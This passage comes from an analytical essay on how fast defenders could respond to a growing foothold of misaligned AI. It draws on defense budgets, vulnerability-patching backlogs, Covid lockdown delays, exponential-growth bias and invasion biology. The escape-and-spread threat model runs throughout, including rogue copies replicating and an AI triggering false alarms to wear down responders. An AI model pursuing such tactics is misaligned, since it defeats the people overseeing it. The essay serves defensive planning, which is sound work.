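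All of these countries knew they were at war. Harrison finds that those near the front line put a larger part of their populations into the military, but a hidden foothold has no front line. Russia, which chose its war and has fought most of it abroad, only doubled its military share in four years. Cooper (2026) reports in *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War* that the Russian government planned to cut that share to 6.3% in 2026 as budget pressures mounted, though Cooper expected later amendments. So the peacetime figures are a better guide to what a majority would spend before it recognized the danger.

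### Cybersecurity and AI safety

Ordinary cybersecurity is closer to the defense a foothold would face. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, found in a 2024 survey that organizations typically spent about 9% of their technology budgets on information security. The market-research firm Gartner forecast worldwide security spending of $213 billion for 2025, a little under 0.2% of world output.

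Those two fractions give very different ratios of defenders' resources to the foothold's. If the foothold holds a thousandth of the world's computers and defenders use 9% of the rest, they use 90 times as many as it has. If it holds a thousandth of all wealth and defenders spend 0.2% of the rest, they spend only twice what it has. Most of that money goes to protection against ordinary criminals, which would stop some of the foothold's break-ins but wouldn't find the computers it rents legitimately.

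AI developers don't routinely publish the share of their computing power or staff that goes to safety research, monitoring and security, so there is no reliable figure for the industry's mobilized fraction. A few disclosures give some idea of the scale. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests how people might misuse its models and is only part of the company's safety staff, had about 15 researchers in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, equal to about four and a half hours of the company's revenue that quarter.

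OpenAI made the best-known commitment in July 2023, when it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, over four years, to a new team called Superalignment. The team worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, and Fortune reported at the time that the team's computing budget had never come close to 20%.

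The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power while OpenAI's total was growing about fourfold a year. A fifth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2023 would have been 1.2% of what it used two years later. Barak's proposal to give safety a fixed fraction of computing power at all times would avoid this problem if companies kept to it.

### Why spending more may not buy more protection

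Money a government sets aside may not reach the defenders for years. The United States allocated $127 billion to its defense department to support Ukraine between 2022 and 2025 but had paid out only $65.1 billion by the end of 2025, according to SIPRI. Governments can also relabel what they already do as defense. NATO's new spending target lets members count some "defence- and security-related" projects, and Italy reportedly tried to include a bridge to Sicily. SIPRI warns that figures inflated this way can misrepresent what armed forces are able to do.

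Fast mobilization also wastes money. Harrison quotes American officers who warned in March 1942 that the country would have "guns without gun sights, tanks without guns, planes without bomb sights", and adds that some countries could absorb such mistakes and others couldn't. If only a tenth of defense spending is useful, a majority that mobilizes 1% of its resources has a useful defense no larger than the foothold, while one that mobilizes 10% still outmatches the foothold ten to one.

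Spreading the defense thinly is a more serious problem. If a thousand organizations share the majority's chips equally and each uses 1% of its own for defense, each has about 200 defending chips. A foothold that directs all 20,000 of its chips against one organization outnumbers those defending chips a hundred to one, even though the majority has ten times as many defending chips as the foothold has chips. The defenders can use their combined strength only if they share warnings, fixes and staff. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had trouble sharing warnings even among its own teams.

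When members share a defense, each is also tempted to let the others pay for it. NATO's members agreed in 2014 to spend at least 2% of their output on defense by 2024. Tian and colleagues report that only 11 of 31 did so in 2023, the year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The number reached 23 of 32 in 2025, when the United States still accounted for 60% of the alliance's spending. Open-source software has the same problem. Thousands of companies may depend on a program that a few volunteers maintain, and each company benefits from a fix whether or not it helped pay for it.

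The law limits what a defender can do, however many resources it commits. A company that discovers rogue copies on someone else's servers generally can't break in and delete them. It has to persuade the owner to act or get help from the police and the courts.

### Could the majority move its AI to defense within hours?

The historical comparisons may understate how quickly a majority could shift resources to defense. The United States needed years to turn car factories into tank factories, but chips could be switched from answering customers' questions to reading security logs within a day. If the majority moved a tenth of the 20 million chips to defense, those 2 million chips could run 250,000 copies of a model that needs eight chips per copy, compared with the foothold's 2,500. At $2 per chip per hour, the majority would give up about $96 million worth of computing power a day, which it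 could easily afford in an emergency.

The majority can also defend against a foothold it hasn't discovered. Ordinary hardening, such as fixing a flaw in a widely used program, hinders both known and unknown footholds, and the majority already has commercial reasons to pay for it.

Some organizations have used AI to fix security flaws in their software very quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public because of its hacking skills. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the browser maker Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Business customers used another model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic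 attributes their speed largely to their fixing their own code.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Progress has been much slower on the flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's open-source software and reports to the people who maintain the code. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the results, and Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserves some of the dashboard's figures from May.

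| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | +91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 | +3.2 |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 | +18 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed rose from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. At the average pace since May, maintainers would take almost four years to clear it, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

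Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a harsher analysis by the security company VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Another 1,654 entries, more than a fifth of Anthropic's public ledger, were duplicates, a good example of wasted effort. Anthropic had added 4,613 entries since September, but the number marked as fixed had risen by only 15.

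Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains why the two counts of fixes differ. VulnCheck counts fixes by the status recorded in the ledger, while Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Anthropic's count is probably the better measure of protection. Neither count includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products, so both understate what the project has achieved. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and ended its analysis with an advertisement for its own products.

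Also, some unfixed reports are harmless. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no security flaw and six described real but minor ones. VulnCheck lists 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, and knows of only two that attackers have used. Slow fixing therefore doesn't seem to have done much harm so far, although a capable foothold might use flaws that today's criminals ignore.

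The bottleneck is human labor. Poireault reports that Anthropic said in October it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" and had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Moving another 100,000 AI copies to the search would lengthen the maintainers' backlog. To shorten it, the copies would have to check the findings and write fixes that maintainers could trust. Cornelißen runs a much smaller project that verifies each finding and supplies evidence before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings.

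An emergency would probably speed up patching. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, the company tries to agree on a manageable pace before it sends a project many reports, but it makes an exception for flaws that attackers are already using. Maintainers might also let AI systems install fixes without human review. That would remove much of the delay, but it would also let those systems change software that the whole majority depends on, and that power would be very useful to a misaligned system.

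Even a finished fix protects only the computers that install it. Organizations take a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers are known to be using and 107 days to fix others, according to Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. The data are from February 2026, before the latest models, so the delay may have changed. Attackers move much faster, according to findings by the security company Rapid7 reported in Pogorelec (2026), *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. A foothold that doubles every three months would nearly double in 87 days, and throughout that time it could still break into half of the affected organizations through a flaw that defenders had already announced.

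## Why do defenders respond late to early growth?

Slow patching is one kind of late response, and OpenAI's delay in linking its own agents to the Hugging Face attack was another. Such delays can have four causes. Defenders may miss the signal, or they may see it but misjudge how fast the threat is growing. They may wait for certainty because false alarms are disruptive. Or they may be sure of the danger but lack the authority or a plan to act. Better monitoring can help defenders see the threat, but it doesn't give them the authority to stop it.

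All four causes appeared in the Covid-19 pandemic. A virus is easier to contain than a misaligned AI would be, because it doesn't plan or deliberately evade detection.

### What did a week cost?

On March 16, 2020, the British government advised people to isolate and keep their distance, and on March 23 it ordered a lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) says that the lockdown should have come a week earlier and that about 23,000 fewer people would then have died in England by July 1.

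That figure comes from a simulation. Knock and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, fitted a model of how the virus spread in care homes and the wider community to regional data from England, then estimated the effect of locking down a week earlier. In the simulation, first-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400). Even if the model is right, the week's delay could have caused anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths.

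Britain's statistics regulator objected to how the Inquiry presented this. Humpherson (2026) wrote in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that "established" in the executive summary overstated the certainty. The summary also didn't mention that the simulation had moved the voluntary measures of March 16 forward by a week. The Inquiry's secretary, Connah, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definite but said the finding on timing rested on all the evidence.

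Other critics reject the estimate itself. In *Was R &lt; 1 before the English lockdowns?*, Wood and Wit (2021) rebuilt the model, which had let the trend in transmission change only on 12 dates, mostly those of government measures. When they let the trend vary more freely, they found that the reproduction number had probably fallen below one some days before the lockdown. They see no sound basis for using the model to estimate how many people would have died had the lockdown started at a different time. According to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, the Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson similarly complain that the Inquiry presented speculative modeling as historical fact.

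If Wood and Wit are right, milder measures and people's own caution had already made infections start to fall. But that caution would probably have saved more lives if it had begun a week sooner, so their objection is more about which measures were necessary than about whether delay led to more deaths.

Researchers who modeled 3,142 American counties got a similar result. In their model, starting the country's control measures one week earlier reduced deaths by May 3, 2020 by 54%, or about 35,000. Starting two weeks earlier reduced them by 89%. In the New York area, where the virus was spreading fastest, starting one week earlier reduced deaths by 86%. The researchers acknowledge that they left out the uncertainty, logistics and public reluctance that make early action hard. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review, describes a model of China's outbreak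 with 40,991 cases if the measures had come five days earlier and 351,874 if they had come five days later.

The harm from a delay depends on how many times the threat doubles before defenders respond. An epidemic that doubles every three days grows fivefold in a week. A foothold that doubles every three months grows by only about 5% in a week and would take seven months to grow fivefold. Copies that doubled every 54 minutes, the pace of the replication chain described earlier, would grow fivefold in just over two hours.

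### Not seeing the signal

British officials had too few tests to know how far Covid-19 had spread. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says that by March 13, 2020, it was clear the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates.

A shortage of tests can also hide how fast a threat is growing. In the American model, the share of infections confirmed by testing fell from about 18% in mid-March to less than 10% by March 30. Testing capacity had increased substantially, but infections had grown faster. If infections grow tenfold while the confirmed share falls from 18% to 10%, confirmed cases grow only 5.6-fold. A security team that can investigate only a fixed number of alerts a week would underestimate a foothold's growth for the same reason.

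The information defenders do have is out of date. The American researchers assumed an average of nine days between a person becoming contagious and a test confirming it, long enough for an epidemic that doubles every three days to grow eightfold. When they simulated lifting the restrictions, confirmed cases kept falling for almost two weeks while a new wave was building.

### Misjudging growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast a quantity will keep growing, often by extending it in a nearly straight line. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated it in 1975 by asking people to intuitively continue exponential series shown as numbers or graphs.

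A series that follows *y* = e^(*bx*) grows by a factor of e^*b* at each step. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that people in the 1975 experiments continued such series as if the factor were αe^(β*b*), with α at or slightly above 1 and β typically below 0.2. If a series doubles at every step, a person with α = 1 and β = 0.2 expects it to grow by only 15% a step. After ten steps, the person expects it to be four times its starting size, when it is actually 1,024 times that size. Ten doublings are also enough for a foothold one thousandth the size of the majority to reach the majority's current size. As the paper's title says, showing people more of the series didn't help.

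*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in late March 2020, when cases were doubling about every three days. In one, participants estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated growth over the five days by 46%.

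In another study, some participants first read a short reminder that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget this. The reminder partly corrected their estimates, and they supported social distancing more than a control group did. The evidence for the effect on support is not overwhelming, since a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty if the reminder had no effect.

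In the remaining experiment, all participants received the current number of cases and the doubling time, but only some were asked to work out a 15-day forecast in three-day steps. Those who did made forecasts 173% higher than those of people who went straight to the final number. So working through the doublings helps much more than just hearing how long one takes. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, a replication with students in Germany, also found that a brief lesson could reduce the bias and raise support for restrictions.

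Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, tested whether doubling times are easier to understand than percentages. Participants estimated how many cases there would be after 30 days, starting from 974, and how many slower growth would avoid.

| Question | How participants heard the rate | Share biased | Median answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with slow growth | 9% a day | 65% | 5,000 | 12,923 |
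| | Doubling every 8 days | 41% | 15,000 | 13,105 |
| Cases with fast growth | 26% a day | 90% | 15,000 | 999,253 |
| | Doubling every 3 days | 67% | 256,000 | 997,376 |
| Cases avoided by slowing it | From 26% to 9% a day | 94% | 8,600 | 986,330 |
| | Doubling time from 3 to 8 days | 87% | 82,000 | 984,271 |

When growth was fast, the median participant who heard the doubling time missed about two of the ten doublings, while the median participant who heard the percentage growth rate missed six. Both groups were worst at estimating how much slowing the growth would help, which a defender has to judge when deciding whether early action is worthwhile.

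Knowing that people underestimate exponential growth does little to prevent the mistake. In Schonger and Sele's *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), more than 80% of the people asked to estimate case numbers expected others to guess too low, yet they guessed too low themselves.

It is unclear how long the benefit of a lesson lasts. Lammers and colleagues measured the benefit in the same session as the lesson, so their results can't show whether people would still remember the lesson in the next emergency. They do cite earlier research in which people who had lived through Israel's hyperinflation in the early 1980s were more receptive to such lessons.

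Changing how growth is displayed may work better than teaching people about it. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people misjudged a series considerably less when it fell instead of rising, although even then only about a quarter of those who saw numbers judged it correctly. A security team could report how many clean machines remain for each compromised one (1,000, then 500, then 250) instead of how many machines the intruder holds.

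A security team can also leave the extrapolation to software, so the bias probably matters less for the team than for the executives, ministers and voters who have to approve costly measures while the numbers are still small. But the software's projection depends on having the right growth rate. According to their minutes, the British government's scientific advisers changed their estimate of Covid-19's doubling time from about five days to about three on March 23, 2020, the day the government announced the lockdown. Over two weeks, cases grow sevenfold if they double every five days and 25-fold if they double every three.

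### The case for waiting

Defenders who reacted fully to every early signal would waste most of their effort. More than half of the reports that cURL's maintainer examined described no security flaw, and raw alarms are usually even less reliable.

Suppose an alarm is real with probability *p*. Responding to a false alarm costs *C*, and waiting for more evidence about a real one costs *L*. Defenders should act at once only if

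*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Defenders can lose more money by acting on every alarm than by waiting. If one alarm in a hundred is real, shutting down a data center costs $1 million, and a week's delay on a real alarm costs $50 million, then defenders who always act spend $99 million on false alarms for every $50 million they save. False alarms can also reduce trust. Staff who have lost a day's work to 99 false alarms may ignore the hundredth alarm, and customers may leave.

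Faster growth weakens the case for waiting. If the threat grew so fast that a week's delay cost $200 million, defenders would be right to act at once even if only one alarm in a hundred were real. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* notes that learning more about a disease before choosing a response is sometimes best, but that an epidemic as fast as early Covid-19 leaves effectively no time for that.

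A cheap first step can also make it worthwhile to respond early. If defenders could stop the foothold just as well by isolating a few suspicious machines for $100,000 as by shutting down the data center, they would spend about $10 million on false alarms to save $50 million. But a misaligned AI, unlike a virus, could set off false alarms on purpose until defenders stopped responding.

Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) argue in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* that Britain overreacted. They put the cost of its measures at £1 trillion or more and the benefit at 3 million years of life at most, or over £330,000 for each year saved. The health service normally pays up to about £30,000 per year of life for a new drug. They also fault the government for studying the benefits of its measures in much more detail than the long-term harm from lost income and schooling. The cost figure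 probably overstates the overreaction because, as they acknowledge, some of the damage would have happened under any response. It also covers the whole pandemic, and a brief measure taken early could have cost far less.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that in autumn 2020 Scotland quickly introduced strict local measures, which slowed the growth in cases and avoided a nationwide lockdown that season, while England imposed weak restrictions and had to lock down on November 5. Scotland's success didn't last, because all four UK governments then reacted too late to the more contagious Alpha variant.

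### Knowing and still not acting

The scale of the British epidemic had become clear by March 13, but the lockdown came ten days later, partly because the country was unprepared for one. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that none of the four governments had adequately planned for a national lockdown, and that the health department had given misleading assurances that the country was ready for a pandemic. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland relied too heavily on London to lead.

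The second wave is better evidence that authority and willingness to act matter separately from knowledge. By autumn 2020 these governments had months of experience with the virus and clear warnings from their advisers. The Welsh government received advice on October 5 that it needed tighter restrictions and began a two-week "firebreak" on October 23. In Northern Ireland, ministers from rival parties argued before agreeing to a four-week closure, although advisers had asked for six weeks. Disagreement over the harm restrictions would do probably explains such delays better than too few tests or a poor grasp of exponential growth.

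Experience eventually helped. When the Delta variant appeared in 2021, all four governments postponed easing restrictions to give the vaccination campaign more time. They already had restrictions in place, so they only had to keep them.

Defenders can respond very quickly when they have the power to act and a tool ready, as Tether did after the Binance theft. An AI company could prepare similarly by deciding in advance what evidence allows the engineer on duty to shut down a cluster, and by promising not to punish anyone who does so over a false alarm.

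## When do rare invaders and tumor cells spread, and when are they eliminated?

Many small populations die out before anyone responds, so defenders who act late sometimes still win. Ecologists have records of thousands of species that people carried to new places, and cancer researchers can watch tumors start, stall or vanish in mice. Nobody has comparable records for misaligned AI. Seeds and tumor cells don't plan, so the biology is better evidence about chance, crowding and removal than about what an AI that can plan would do.

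### Growing from small numbers

Ecologists call a newly arrived species an invader and the species already in place the residents. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* defines the invasion growth rate as the invader's average growth rate per individual while it is rare and the residents are at a steady state. The invader can increase from small numbers if this rate is positive, but dies out if it is negative, unless conditions change.

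The residents largely set those conditions. Suppose a lake has enough food for 1,000 fish of a new species, which would grow by 50% a year with no competitors. If *N* resident fish eat the same food, the new species grows at a yearly rate of roughly 0.5 × (1 − *N*/1,000). With 800 residents, it grows by 10% a year. If the residents need less food, so the lake supports 1,200 of them, the new species shrinks by 10% a year.

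The rate describes growth only while the newcomer is rare, so a newcomer with a positive rate may not take over. Two species can coexist if each can invade a lake that the other already fills.

### Strategies that keep rare rivals out

In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price applied the same test to behavior. They called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone in a population follows it, no rare alternative can displace it. Write *E*(*A*, *B*) for the payoff to an animal that plays *A* against one that plays *B*. Strategy *S* is stable against *T* if

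*E*(*S*, *S*) > *E*(*T*, *S*),

or if those two payoffs are equal and *E*(*S*, *T*) > *E*(*T*, *T*). The first comparison usually decides the matter, because a rare *T* player meets almost nobody but *S* players. If it is a tie, the few meetings with *T* players decide.

Suppose pairs of animals compete for food worth 6 units. A "hawk" fights until it wins or gets hurt, and it loses 4 units if hurt. A "dove" makes threats but retreats from a hawk. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 6 or losing 4, so they average 1 each, while two doves average 3 each.

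| | Payoff against a hawk | Payoff against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1 | 6 |
| Dove | 0 | 3 |

A rare dove among hawks gets a payoff of 0 while the hawks get 1, so doves can't spread. A rare hawk among doves gets 6 while the doves get 3, so hawks spread. Hawk is therefore the stable strategy, even though each individual would get 3 in a population of doves and gets only 1 in a population of hawks.

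If an injury lowers a hawk's score by 10 instead of 4, two hawks average −2 when they fight. A rare dove among hawks then scores higher than the hawks, and a rare hawk among doves still scores higher than the doves. Each type therefore spreads when it is rare, and the population settles at 60% hawks, where both types average 1.2.

Mohseni's condition for policing AI systems is an invasion test of this kind. It compares what monitors take from misaligned variants with what aligned variants leave to people. Such tests normally assume that individuals meet at random. In the first example, if doves met one another with probability *r*, they would average 3*r* while hawks averaged 1, so doves would spread if *r* were above one third. Copies of one AI could likewise deal mostly with one another, so a group of them might spread even if scattered copies would not.

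### Dying out by chance

Even a newcomer with a positive growth rate can disappear, because its first few members may all happen to die before they reproduce. In the simplest birth-death model, each individual produces another at rate *b* and dies at rate *d*. Let *q* be the chance that one founder's line eventually dies out. The founder dies before reproducing with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*). Otherwise it reproduces first, and two lines then have to die out, which happens with probability *q*². So

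*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + *q*² × *b*/(*b* + *d*).

The solutions are 1 and *d*/*b*. The chance of extinction is *d*/*b* if *b* is larger than *d*, and otherwise extinction is certain. *Bet-hedging against demographic fluctuations* (2017) gives the same result for a single founder in a model where the population eventually reaches a ceiling. If the lines of *n* founders are independent, the chance that all of them die out is (*d*/*b*)^*n*, which *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022) gives in different symbols.

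In the middle column of the table, each individual produces 1.25 others a month on average and dies at a rate of 1 a month. The population then grows at 25% a month and doubles in a little under three months, about as fast as the foothold in many of the earlier examples. Even so, a line started by a single individual has an 80% chance of dying out.

| Founders | All lines die out if *d*/*b* = 0.5 | If *d*/*b* = 0.8 | If *d*/*b* = 0.95 |
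|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 13% | 51% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 60% |
| 30 | almost never | 0.1% | 21% |
| 100 | almost never | almost never | 0.6% |

Most of the failures come early. With *d*/*b* = 0.8, 47% of single-founder lines are extinct within a month and 76% within six months. The lines that last six months average about 18 members, while the average over all lines, including the extinct ones, is only 4.5. An observer who saw only the survivors would estimate the growth rate at 49% a month, almost twice the true rate. Defenders could make this mistake with AI, since they would be more likely to notice a foothold that had been lucky.

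A high growth rate also doesn't guarantee a good chance of survival. Suppose one newcomer has *b* = 6 and *d* = 4, and another has *b* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.5. The first grows twice as fast, but a single founder's line dies out two times in three, versus one in three for the second. In *Quantifying invasibility*, Pande, Tsubery and Shnerb (2022) criticize the use of average growth to predict invasions more generally. They note that average growth sometimes rises while the chance of invasion falls, and they give formulas that also use the variability of growth. An AI whose copies spread quickly but rarely last could therefore be less likely to gain a foothold than one that spreads slowly and loses few copies.

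Competition with residents lowers a founder's chances too. *Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion* (2019) models two species that share some of their resources, and counts an invasion as successful if the newcomer reaches half the total population before dying out. A lone newcomer's chance of success is about one minus the overlap between the two species' needs, so at 90% overlap, about one newcomer in ten succeeds.

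The formula for several founders doesn't hold if one event can kill them all. Suppose ten founders have *d*/*b* = 0.8, but a storm has a 50% chance of destroying everything at a site before the population can spread. If all ten start at one site, they fail 55% of the time, compared with 11% without storms. If each starts at a separate site with its own weather, they fail 35% of the time. Scattering helps here because the founders don't need one another, but it would hurt a species with an Allee effect.

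### How often do introduced species succeed?

The best-known estimate of how often introduced species become established and harmful is the "tens rule", which Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter set out in 1996. Under this rule, about a tenth of the species people introduce establish self-sustaining populations and about a tenth of those become pests, so about one introduced species in a hundred would do serious harm.

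Later research found much higher rates for animals. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) examined all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. People had introduced only about 5% of these species to the other continent, but about half of those introduced became established, and about half of the established species spread. So about one in four introduced species spread, 25 times the share that the tens rule predicts will become pests, although a species can spread without becoming a pest. *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke, 2008) found that both mammals and birds succeed much more often worldwide than the rule predicts. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* cites a global record of 1,466 bird introductions, of which 744 failed to establish a population.

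*Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024) tested the rule's second step in plants, using 9,501 established species and 2,924 invasive ones. On average, 17% of established species did harm at the scale of a country and 25% at the scale of a continent. In well-sampled places the share ranged from 7.2% to 33.8%, and it was higher on islands. *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), a summary of the study by NE CASC, an American climate-adaptation center, suggests a "twenties rule" instead, though the average for the northeastern states and Canadian provinces was only 11.1%.

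Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012), in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, had already placed the tens rule among the less well supported of six leading hypotheses. Even the newer rates may be too high, because species that died out soon after arriving may have left no record. Most introductions seem to fail, but the fraction that succeeds depends so much on the organism and the place that no single percentage would be a sensible guess for AI.

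### More founders and more attempts

Ecologists call the total number of individuals that people introduce, whether all at once or over many occasions, propagule pressure. Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, combined 56 studies and found that species with more founders were consistently more likely to establish. The effect was smaller in analyses that accounted for other factors, perhaps because some traits that help a species establish are also associated with large introductions.

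In the eleven experiments where researchers set the number of founders, ten times as many founders multiplied the odds of success by about 11. If ten founders had a 20% chance, a hundred would have about a 74% chance. The number mattered most between 10 and 100. Most populations with fewer than 10 founders failed, and most with close to 100 succeeded. The birth-death model gives similar results when *d*/*b* is about 0.95, with a 40% chance of success for ten founders and over 99% for a hundred.

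Cassey and colleagues conclude that managers can be reasonably confident a species won't establish only if fewer than ten individuals are released, and even that doesn't eliminate the risk. In 1905 five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague, and their descendants spread across Europe in under 30 years. *Successful Biological Invasion despite a Severe Genetic Load* describes a bee that reached North America in very small numbers and has persisted for over a century, although inbreeding cut its potential growth by about 30%. These cases show that a few founders can be enough, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar escapes failed.

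More introductions make a species likelier to establish itself, but may do little to make it invasive. *Propagule pressure from historic U.S. plant sales explains establishment but not invasion* (Fertakos and Bradley, 2024) examined ornamental plants once sold in the United States. A species was likely to establish if people had introduced it to as few as eight locations. However, the number of introductions did not predict well which established species became invasive. The plant's traits and local conditions may matter more for that. Similarly, each escape of a misaligned model would give it another chance at a foothold, but whether the foothold grew would depend more on the model's abilities and the majority's defenses.

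Distance also limited how fast the muskrats spread. The square root of the area they occupied grew at a constant rate, so the edge of their range advanced at a steady speed. An area that grows this way quadruples between the fifth year and the tenth but grows by only 56% between the twentieth and the twenty-fifth. Animals in the middle of the range have no empty land next to them, so most of the expansion comes from those at the edge. A copy of an AI can reach a computer on another continent as easily as one next door, so distance wouldn't slow a foothold much, although a shortage of suitable computers would.

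### Removing an invader

Eradication means removing every individual of a population, including any seeds that could start it again. Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn (2002) compared attempts to eradicate agricultural weeds according to how much land the weeds had infested.

| Area infested | Result |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 hectare | Eradication is usually feasible |
| 1 to 1,000 hectares | Between a quarter and a third of attempts succeeded |
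| More than 1,000 hectares | Unlikely to succeed, because costs rise so steeply |

The upper limit has exceptions. Over more than 50 years, an American campaign cut the area infested with witchweed, a crop parasite, from 162,000 hectares to less than 1,000. But the campaign needed persistent funding, and the last few plants can cost more to remove than all the others.

Two studies by overlapping teams tested whether the size of an infestation is the deciding factor. *When are eradication campaigns successful?* (Pluess, Cannon and colleagues, 2012) analyzed 136 campaigns against insects and other invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. Of the factors tested, including how fast the authorities reacted, only the extent of the infestation was significantly related to success. *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012) used more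 flexible methods on 173 campaigns, of which 51% succeeded. This time, campaigns that began within four years of someone noticing the infestation succeeded more often, as did those that began before it passed a critical extent.

The two results are compatible if delay is harmful mainly because it lets the infestation spread. A slow-spreading weed may still be easy to remove after five years, while a fast-spreading one may be too widespread to eradicate after one year. Neither analysis could test the effect of money and labor, because few campaigns record them. The success rate may be slightly too low, since the researchers counted campaigns still under way in December 2009 as failures.

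Campaigns against invasive animals on islands have a much better record. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* counts 1,550 attempts on 998 islands since 1872, most of them against rats. Of the 1,227 completed attempts with no later reinvasion, 88% succeeded. The sea keeps most newcomers out, and poison works well on rats. Managers also probably favor islands where they expect to succeed.

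On a mainland, new arrivals can undo a successful eradication campaign. *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand* ranks the ability to keep a species from returning as the most important condition for eradication, ahead of infestation size and how long the seeds survive.

Seeds can also lie in the soil for years after the last visible plant is gone. Queensland fought several small populations of yellow sneezeweed for more than 40 years. It announced in 2002 that it had eradicated them, after annual searches found no survivors, but several plants turned up in 2007. Unlike a seed, a stored copy of an AI model doesn't have to become active within a certain number of years.

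An eradication campaign also needs authority over the whole area. Cooperation from most landowners may be enough to reduce a weed, but one who refuses can give it a permanent refuge. A single country or cloud provider that refused to search its computers could give an AI foothold the same kind of refuge.

Some invasive plants spread because authorities decided too late to control them, much like the late decisions in the pandemic. Authorities discovered common crupina in the American West and Koster's curse in Hawaii soon after the plants arrived, when they could almost certainly have eradicated them. But they questioned whether the plants would do much damage, and by the time they agreed on control, eradication was no longer possible.

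### How the immune system shapes tumors

A tumor begins with the body's own cells, which makes it harder to recognize than a foreign species. *T‐Cell Immunity and Lung Cancer* cites an estimate that thousands of malignant cells arise in the human body every day. Even at a thousand a day, a person would produce about 29 million in 80 years, and almost none would become cancers. The estimate is rough, and the immune system is only part of the reason so few do. Cells also have internal safeguards, such as the protein p53, that can stop a damaged cell from multiplying.

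Cancer immunoediting is a theory of how the immune system fights tumors and changes them. It divides the process into three phases. In elimination, immune cells find and destroy malignant cells. In equilibrium, some malignant cells survive, but the immune system keeps them from growing into a detectable tumor. *25 Years of Cancer Immunoediting* describes this as the longest phase, possibly lasting years. In escape, cells that the immune system recognizes poorly multiply and form a tumor that it can't control.

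*Cancer immunotherapy in progress* describes an experiment by Shankaran and colleagues (2001) that compared normal mice with mice that lacked lymphocytes, the white blood cells that recognize particular targets. A cancer-causing chemical produced tumors earlier and more often in the mice without lymphocytes. Even without the chemical, these mice developed more tumors in old age than normal mice did. The immune system must therefore have been preventing some tumors in the normal mice.

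The researchers then moved tumors from one mouse to another to see whether growing up under immune attack had changed them.

| Where the tumor first grew | Grew in normal mice | Grew in mice without lymphocytes |
|---|---|---|
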